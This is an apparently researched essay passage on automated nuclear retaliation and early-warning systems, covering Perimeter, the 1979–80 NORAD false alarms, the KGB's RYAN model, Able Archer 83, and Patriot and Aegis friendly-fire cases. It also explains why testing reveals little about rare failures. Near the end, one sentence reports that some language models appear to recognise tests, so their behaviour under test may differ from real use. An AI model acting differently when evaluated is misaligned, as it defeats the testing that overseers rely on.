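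### Two explanations for the secrecy

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically destroy life on earth if anyone launches a nuclear attack on the country. Strangelove, the American president's adviser, points out that such a device is pointless if nobody knows about it. The Soviet ambassador replies that his government was going to announce it on Monday. Strangelove's objection is sound deterrence theory, because a secret device cannot change what a rival believes about the consequences of attacking.

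If the Soviets built Perimeter to deter, they made the mistake depicted in *Dr. Strangelove* by keeping it secret. The best evidence that Soviet officials understood the need to disclose such a system is a parenthesis in Belyakov's memo, which says that activation of the automatic system should come "with a notification to the adversary". But Belyakov was writing about a proposal that his colleagues were neglecting, and none of the testimony describes a plan to announce the Perimeter system that actually existed.

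Two of Thompson's sources, Yarynich and a man named Zheleznyakov, gave him another explanation, that the Soviets had built Perimeter to deter themselves. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov saying that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". If Soviet leaders knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

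Invented numbers illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose leaders receive a warning that may be false. Launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war for nothing, while waiting on a true one would lose them the chance to retaliate. Leaders who think these outcomes equally bad will launch as soon as the warning seems more likely true than false. If they had a system that would still retaliate nine times in ten, waiting on a true warning would be only a tenth as bad, and they should launch only if they are more than about 91 per cent sure. The Soviet Union particularly needed this patience because it could not count on a second kind of sensor to confirm an alarm. The system would have this effect even if the Americans did not know about it.

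Other sources partly support this account. Burr and Savranskaya report that as Soviet political leaders came to understand what nuclear war would mean, they pressed the military to make retaliation a real alternative to striking first. Command missiles were among the improvements that followed. Podvig writes that from the early 1970s, the Soviet forces' main mode of operation was to absorb an attack and then retaliate.

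Surikov, by contrast, told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because the leaders who really knew the systems did not trust them to survive an attack and respond. If he was right, Perimeter did not reassure the people it was supposed to reassure. Kataev also described a second use for the command missiles that would make a hasty launch easier. The centre would fire them when it had detected an attack and had no time for normal launch procedures.

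On balance, Perimeter looks more like a system built to reassure Soviet leaders than a bungled attempt at deterrence, though the clearest statements of that purpose come from men speaking decades later, one of whom had worked on the project. Reassurance explains why the Soviets lost little by keeping the system secret, but it does not explain why they did so, since an announced system could have both reassured leaders in Moscow and deterred leaders in Washington. They may have kept quiet because details of the bunkers and antennas would have helped an enemy destroy them, or simply because they kept most things about their nuclear forces secret.

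### What a hidden system does to a rival's estimates

If American planners in the late 1980s did not know Perimeter existed, they could not have answered any of the four questions a rival has to ask about such a system.

American planners would therefore have underestimated the conditional risk. Suppose they believed that a decapitation strike left a 20 per cent chance of Soviet retaliation, and Perimeter had raised the true figure to 80. The additional 60 percentage points would have made an attack far more dangerous, but would not have discouraged planners who did not know about them. According to Blair, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, so an analyst might have guessed that the Soviets had a similar arrangement. That guess could deter a little, but the analyst would still not have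 known what triggered Perimeter.

That gap mattered because an attacker might have met Perimeter's conditions without intending to. Burr and Savranskaya note that in the late 1970s and the 1980s the Pentagon was adopting plans for limited nuclear strikes, which were meant to control escalation. A strike with a handful of weapons that happened to cut Moscow's communications would have met the conditions of nuclear explosions and lost contact. If the Soviets had already sent the preliminary command, a few officers would then have had to decide whether to launch, with no way of knowing that the attack was limited.

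Perimeter also added to the baseline risk. A RAND report on inadvertent nuclear war lists a false indication of attack by the system as one of three main routes to such a war, alongside a false alarm in an early-warning system and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia. Blair thought the chance of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but clearly higher in a crisis. An incident from the 1970s, which Podvig recounts from Yarynich's book, is somewhat reassuring. The command centre of the Soviet missile forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake, but only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error.

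A secret system of this kind adds danger without deterring rivals. But if Perimeter made Soviet leaders slower to launch on a false alarm, it could have lowered the overall risk of war, even though its own sensors might fail. No public evidence shows which effect was larger.

### Whether anyone would have believed an announcement

If the Soviets had announced Perimeter in 1985, the Americans would have had reason to doubt them, because Khrushchev had exaggerated Soviet missile strength. The Soviets could have supported part of the claim by explaining the November 1984 test to the Americans or inviting them to watch another. American tracking data would have confirmed that a rocket could order a distant missile to launch. But such a test could not have shown whether the system was switched on or whether the officers in the bunker would obey their checklist. Former Soviet insiders disagreed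 about how automatic the system was, even when they had little left to hide.

Recent reporting on Russia also shows that outsiders can learn from procurement records that a bunker is in use, but not what would cause a launch. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used such records to trace a large upgrade of Object 1335, a command bunker in the Urals, between 2018 and 2024. The military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Podvig accepts that the upgrade happened but rejects the word "reactivated", because a chronology of the site shows that it never closed.

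Public statements have not settled that either. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped develop Perimeter, has written that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, an officer still gives the final order, while in automatic mode no further human decision is needed after activation. Podvig doubts that the distinction matters much in a reserve command post. He argues that an officer under a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little that a wire would not. But his own story of the mistaken preliminary command suggests that the distinction does matter, since most of the people who received the command did not do what the procedure required.

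Russian media no longer treat the system as a secret. In September 2026 the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok said on a Russian news site that no enemy could escape retaliation by paralysing the leadership, because Perimeter existed to prevent this (Tyulyubaeva, 2026, *Expert Khodarenok explained the purpose of Russia's Perimeter system*). Foreign governments can now take the system into account, but they still have to guess how it is configured.

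### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own system. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI were shrinking the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They suggested an AI system that would detect the attack and direct American forces according to decisions made in advance.

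The idea drew quick criticism. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described it as giving AI control over the launch button and noted its similarity to the Soviet system. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) agreed that America's adversaries were modernising their arsenals but argued that the United States should not pursue a dead hand of its own.

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal resembles Perimeter less than its borrowed name suggests. Perimeter responds only after nuclear explosions and a loss of communication with the leadership, and according to Yarynich it gave Soviet leaders a reason not to rush. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deal with a shortage of time by responding faster, which means relying on a machine to assess an attack while the missiles are still in flight. Podvig sees the real danger of automation in this assessment of early warning, where a person may still notice that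 something is wrong, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

An American system would at least not have been secret, since its advocates argued for it in public. But if the software were trained to identify an attack, publishing the decisions made in advance would not tell Russia and China what it might mistake for one. Its engineers would have to train and test it on simulations, because nobody has records of a real nuclear missile attack.

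## The false alarms of 1979–80 and the Soviet war scare of 1983

On 9 November 1979, warning computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers, showed a Soviet missile attack that existed only in test software. Four days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter about the false alarm. Their exchange is a rare record of one nuclear power judging the risk that another's machines would cause an accident.

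### Test data on live screens

According to documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing a computer with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the regular warning display. Newspapers reported instead that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Nobody could reproduce the failure afterwards, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a machine or both had caused it.

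As designed, the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard.

The alarm ended when people checked it against other evidence, including warning systems that showed no launches. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. In the State Department's *TNF* (1979), American diplomats told NATO allies that every command had recognised the data as false in under six minutes, but did not mention the airborne command post.

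Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, described a closer call in his memoirs. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that a military assistant, William Odom, had phoned at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other systems showed no missiles. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November 1979 alarm. But a later alarm, on 3 June 1980, also came in the early morning, and Odom listened in on that night's conference call. Gates or Brzezinski may have confused the two alarms.

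### A chip worth 46 cents

The alarms of 1980 came from a failing computer chip. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages with a count of detected missiles to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The count was normally 000, but the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Routine messages evidently looked so much like real warnings that a wrong digit was enough to indicate an attack.

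On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. On 3 June it showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, according to a Pentagon memo published by the National Security Archive. No other command centre had a warning on its screens, and the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders went no further. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had judged the warning false.

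NORAD kept its computers running to find the fault, and the false warning recurred on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers resolved it at a lower level this time, but that some crews started their engines again.

The defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Brown warned that an unrelated fault might cause another false alarm, but he was confident that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan later objected that if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous.

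NORAD got a separate computer for testing, after an earlier request had been refused for lack of money. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also introduced procedures for confirming a warning before commanders raised the readiness of their forces.

### Brezhnev's complaint and the American reply

It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the November alarm as it happened. Brezhnev's message cites only "reports", and American newspapers had printed the story two days earlier. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered the message on 13 November to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who sent Carter the text.

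Brezhnev wrote that a false signal of a nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and asked what kind of mechanism allowed it to happen. He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or the defence secretary, which suggested to him that the world could come to the brink of catastrophe without the president's knowledge. He wrote that errors had to be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent", and rejected a computer fault as an excuse because people had made the decisions.

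This was a complaint about baseline risk, the danger the Soviet Union faced no matter how it behaved. Brezhnev had little basis for estimating that risk because he knew that one alarm had happened, but not how often such alarms occurred or how close this one had come to causing a launch.

The Soviet Union had made similar mistakes twice in the previous two years. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a commander in the Far East who was showing a party official around a radar site in January 1978. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff before an army command centre cancelled it, about seven minutes before the imaginary impact. In March 1979 the Soviet system treated an American missile trajectory used for calibration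 as a real one. Brezhnev mentioned neither incident in his message, and may not have known of them.

American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's alarm was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. He had some grounds for suspicion. The Soviet news agency had just made the same argument publicly, and NATO was due to decide in December whether to station new American missiles in Western Europe.

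Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it unwise to look for hidden motives. In a memo of 16 November, published by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans would not worry about a similar alarm in the Soviet Union. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. About six weeks earlier, according to the National Security Archive, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon had misidentified an object falling from space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers had convened a threat conference. Shulman drafted a milder reply that called Soviet concern understandable and agreed that there should be no such errors.

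Washington sent the harsher reply partly by accident. Brzezinski had written "he is right!!" beside Shulman's argument against sending another protest, but Vance approved the harsh draft by mistake and did not want to reopen the question. On 4 December a mid-level American official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under "reliable control". The Soviets answered on 19 December that their concern had been "profound and natural" and that they had not wanted a polemic.

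Odom and Shulman could both have been right, since Soviet leaders could use the incident politically and also had reason to worry about it. The American reply addressed only the political use. It assured Moscow of "reliable control" but offered nothing Moscow could check, although Washington had just explained to its allies how the safeguards had worked. After the June alarms, the Soviet foreign minister and Dobrynin raised the subject again. The new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, told Dobrynin that human judgement stood between a false signal and a war.

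### A score for the balance of power

By then the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was using a computer model to judge when the United States might be tempted to attack. The model was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", though some documents call it VRYAN, with the V standing for "surprise". These details come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by an outside panel, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The report, which the US government released in part in 2015, draws on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

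According to the board, the model drew on 40,000 weighted data points on military, political and economic strength. The KGB reportedly chose factors that it thought had been decisive in the Second World War, and about 200 employees entered new data. The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable margin of safety |
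| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | Reading by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

The KGB began using the model in 1979 and reportedly sent monthly results to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Some analysts expected the score to rise as Soviet technology improved, but it fell.

The score measured Soviet strength relative to American strength. It could warn of an attack only if a decisively stronger United States would be inclined to strike, as KGB analysts assumed. It could also fall without any hostile act. If Soviet power had stood still after 1984, American growth of 12.5 per cent would have lowered the score from 45 to 40.

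The model may still have been right about Soviet weakness. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. If the model was right about this, any mistake was in inferring American intentions from American strength.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored sentence in the report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling that low. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had any plan tied to the score, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking. The board suspected that a single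 number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

### Collecting by checklist

In the spring of 1981, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told an agency conference that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), he said the KGB's "main objective" was now "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". RYAN grew from a model into a worldwide search for warning signs.

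*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) describes the signs the KGB wanted its officers to look for. Political signs included full car parks at government buildings and officials leaving dinners abruptly. Military signs included extra maintenance on missiles and large troop movements. Officers were also to watch for blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to evacuate their collections.

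Most of these indicators also occur for innocent reasons, but officers had little freedom to say so. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, KGB posts had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Headquarters could then take the answers to its own questions as fresh evidence of danger. CIA historian Benjamin Fischer found in a 1997 CIA monograph that the KGB had also abandoned its usual caution and tradecraft in collecting these indicators.

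A checklist of warning signs can mislead even if every item on it is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put the chance of an imminent attack at 1 in 10,000, and that full car parks are nine times more likely before an attack than in an ordinary week. Seeing full car parks then raises their estimate to about 9 in 10,000. If they also see troop movements and missile maintenance, each nine times more likely before an attack, and treat the three signs as independent, their estimate rises to about 7 per cent. But a single military exercise can produce all three signs, in which case together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

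Miles doubts that RYAN frightened anybody in 1983, because it was still a research project. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and its allies were still arguing over which indicators to include; the list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues in October 1983 that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought RYAN was a waste of time.

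This is hard to reconcile with the board's account of a model that had produced monthly reports since 1979. The two accounts may describe different parts of RYAN. The board's figures, which come from sources that the censors removed, concern the KGB's scoring of national power. Miles relies mainly on East European archives that record the later, shared work on indicators. If the accounts do describe different parts, the Politburo could have been receiving unfavorable scores in 1983 without having a working system for warning of an attack.

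### Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, the new Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. But the satellite images did not confirm a launch, and he reported the alarm as false. Petrov later explained that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, that a real one would involve far more than a few missiles, and that he did not yet trust the system, which had entered service only nine months earlier. Investigators found that its software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

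Podvig thinks the popular account, in which Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. The computer had apparently sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically. Such alarms arrived there fairly regularly, and officers would probably have recognised this one as false without Petrov. At that stage they could at most have sought authority for the preliminary command, which, as with Perimeter, would not have launched anything.

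Miles argues that Soviet commanders were not expecting an attack, because if they had been, they would have questioned Petrov's report instead of accepting it straight away. That is plausible, but they may have accepted it because they distrusted the satellites. A commander who feared the Americans could still ignore an alarm from a system that often went wrong.

### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons after an imaginary Soviet invasion. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, one squadron of nuclear-capable bombers asked to leave off its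 jamming equipment because of an unexpected balance problem, which may mean the aircraft were carrying an unfamiliar load.

Leonard Perroots, head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and recommended against raising American readiness to match it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid.

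The claim that the exercise nearly caused a war comes mainly from Gordievsky. He recalled that Moscow sent a telegram on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, and he concluded that the KGB feared a countdown to a first strike had begun. Several writers, including Nate Jones and Taylor Downing, have built on his account. Miles sides with sceptics such as Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, and points out that nobody has found the telegram in the archives.

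Warsaw Pact documents support the sceptics. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Their best spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. A Soviet general said his side monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and expected to recognise a real order. The Politburo had met in emergency session after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner in September, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Miles also reports that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, but The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, summarising the board's report, says the alert lasted until the exercise ended. If Miles has the right date, it is strong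 evidence against panic, because frightened commanders are unlikely to have relaxed at the most dangerous moment.

The sceptics' evidence also has limits. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and retired Soviet officers have reasons to deny that they lost their nerve or to discredit a defector. In its more cautious passages, the board wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

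The evidence for a longer-lasting fear is stronger. The Soviet navy cut the launch time of submarines on duty from four hours in 1980 to 20 minutes by the middle of the decade. The armed forces recalled reservists and stopped helping with the harvest. Governments rarely take such disruptive steps for propaganda alone, especially when they keep some of them secret. Warsaw Pact sources also put the range of the new Pershing II missile at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany. Its real range was 1,800 kilometres.

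But fearing growing American strength is different from believing that missiles are about to arrive. In July 1981, Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Most likely, Soviet leaders were seriously worried throughout the early 1980s, but Able Archer did not turn this worry into panic.

### Distrust, dismissal and signals that feed each other

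Distrust of machines probably helped to prevent panic. Soviet operators knew that their warning system was unreliable, and some officials had similar doubts about RYAN. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted that American computers had often mistaken geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks, and argued that the Soviet government should therefore be just as sceptical of its own scientists' systems. The same distrust would be a weakness in a real attack, and it might fade as the machines improved.

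American intelligence agencies erred in the other direction. In May 1984 they concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and dismissed statements to the contrary as propaganda. They may have been right that Soviet leaders did not expect imminent war, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board objected mainly to their certainty. It wanted analysts to weigh each explanation by both its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If analysts put the chance of genuine fear at 20 per cent and of propaganda at 80 per cent, but wrongly rejecting genuine fear would do ten times as much harm, genuine fear would deserve two and a half times as much weight.

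Neither government could be sure how its false alarms would look to the other. Gordievsky's telegram reported an alert at American bases. A faulty chip had caused an alert like this in June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines. In a crisis, KGB officers working through a checklist might have reported the running engines without knowing about the chip. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American false alarm could set off a chain reaction in Soviet warning systems. An official would not rule it out, and said of the Soviets, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

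## Whether operators know the risk of their own systems

The Pentagon official who hoped in 1980 that Soviet warning systems were as secure as American ones assumed that Americans knew how secure their own were. American crews later shot down a civilian aircraft over the Persian Gulf in 1988 and friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, using systems they trusted. These systems were partially autonomous, although they ran on written rules rather than learned software. Investigators left unusually full accounts of what the equipment showed and what the crews believed.

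### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles but could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed the display and fired, as their rules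 of engagement allowed.

The software applied its criteria correctly but still misclassified the Tornado. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because it lost power, and that the crew did not know. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

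The Patriot crew made no mistake by the standards of their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

In a second incident, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot killed as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, described in Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar, believing it was an enemy's. The pilot may still have been right that the battery was a danger to the aircraft.

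The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success even though crews mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the mistaken shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights. But a crew about to fire needs to know how often a target that appears to be a missile is a friendly aircraft. In these figures, that was true of two of the 11 targets that crews fired on as missiles, or nearly one in five.

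The two numbers differ so much because Iraq fired so few missiles. If it had fired 900 and nothing else had changed, friendly aircraft would have been only 2 of 902 targets. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A crew can therefore know a machine's error rate exactly and still not know how much to trust a particular warning. The problem is worse in nuclear early warning, where every alarm of a missile attack so far has been false.

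Some people already knew about some of the danger. The Defense Science Board noted that the main IFF mode had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes an earlier case from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The system's clock had drifted because the computer had been running for so long. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go that long without restarting the computer.

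### The *Vincennes* in 1988

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missile control. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot the airliner down, killing some 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, reported in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), and could compare the crew's memories with second-by-second recordings of what Aegis had measured.

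The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor, but the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Two separate mistakes led them to believe this.

The first was about identity. An operator briefly saw an IFF code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but his IFF set did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, and he left it aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The set probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer never linked that code to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added the label to the large screens in front of the captain.

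The second mistake was about altitude. Shortly before the captain fired, one operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his display must have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking his own display. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator had mentally rejected data that did not fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

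Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of the threat, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One man said the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two men thought the same aircraft was carrying Muslim pilgrims, and their captain judged that it was not a threat.

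Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the crew's errors had changed the outcome, because even without them an unidentified aircraft was flying straight at the ship and ignoring its warnings. The judgement made on the *Sides* counts against Crowe's view, though that ship was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

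### Blaming the machine or the crew

The crew of the *Vincennes* made mistakes even though their equipment measured correctly, but its design contributed to those mistakes. The IFF set did not follow its target, and the large screens could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended that the screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Ding argues more broadly that procurement officials and contractors set the *Vincennes* and Patriot crews up to fail, because they developed the software with little input from the people who would use it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, told Ding that an insect could change the settings on one early Patriot interface by landing on it, and the Army still fielded that interface.

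Specialists still contradict each other about what happened. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, wrote that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, wrote that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The inquiry supports neither version. Crowe pointed out that Aegis did not identify types of aircraft and left that to people.

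Crowe's first account was also wrong. He said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A foreign government would have been even less able to tell whether the machine or the crew had failed. It would need to know this to judge the future risk, because software with overly broad criteria will probably repeat the mistake whenever an aircraft fits them, while a crew that sees what it expects is most dangerous when it expects an attack.

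### Why tests reveal little about rare failures

Suppose engineers want to show that a system fires on a friendly aircraft no more than once in 10,000 encounters. They run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance is 5 per cent, so the engineers solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

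A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one trial fails. The table applies the rule to the number of flights over Iraq, treating each flight as one encounter.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Shootdowns at that rate in 41,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 4,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 410 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 41 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

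Even 30,000 flawless test flights could not have ruled out a failure rate high enough to cause four shootdowns in Iraq, twice the actual number. At the failure rate seen in the war, a more affordable test of 1,000 flights would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding no failures.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If engineers fly 30,000 aircraft with working IFF past a fully equipped battery, they learn little about a Tornado with failed IFF approaching a battery that is missing half its equipment. Ding cites research by Rebecca Slayton, who found that missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in real use. Crews may therefore go to war with a different version from the one that passed the test.

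Real crises provide realistic conditions, but there are too few of them to show that a system's risk is low. Ten crises without a failure give an upper bound on the risk of failure of about 26 per cent per crisis. In the worked model, the rival struck first if it put the baseline risk above 10 per cent, so about 30 crises without a failure would be enough to reassure it. No two nuclear powers have been through 30 comparable crises with the same weapon system in place. Crises also differ, for instance in the alert level of forces. Scharre (2016) argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that as a system becomes more complex, its possible interactions with its surroundings become too numerous for anyone to check.

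### Retraining and opponents

A trial without a failure is evidence only about the version of the software tested. On the strictest view, the count of such trials goes back to zero whenever engineers retrain the system. Under that rule, a developer who can run 1,000 representative trials a month, and who retrains every month, could never show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate per trial is below about 0.3 per cent.

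That is too strict if the new version behaves much like the old one. Engineers can check this by rerunning old cases, but they learn only about those cases. In War on the Rocks (2025), two former Pentagon directors of operational testing warned of the risks of fielding software-defined systems without rigorous testing.

Tests measure how often a system fails on typical cases, but an opponent can look for unusual ones. Suppose a system misreads one flight path in 10,000. An opponent who could try 10,000 random flight paths on a close copy of the software would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that it misreads, and could then use that path every time. Kania notes that deep neural networks, such as those that recognise images, are vulnerable to this kind of deception. Scharre adds that if many weapons share the same flaw, they may all fail at once.

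The owner and the rival could hold very different estimates of the risk that the owner's system will respond to an incursion. The owner may be confident that it will, while the rival knows how to evade it. If the rival makes the incursion, the owner will think the rival is overconfident, even though the rival's estimate is more accurate.

Some current language models also show signs of recognising tests, so their behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

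### How readily people defer to a machine

If the machine's error rate is uncertain, much depends on the people who check its output. They can accept the output too readily (automation bias) or reject it when it deserves more trust than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with a survey experiment on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

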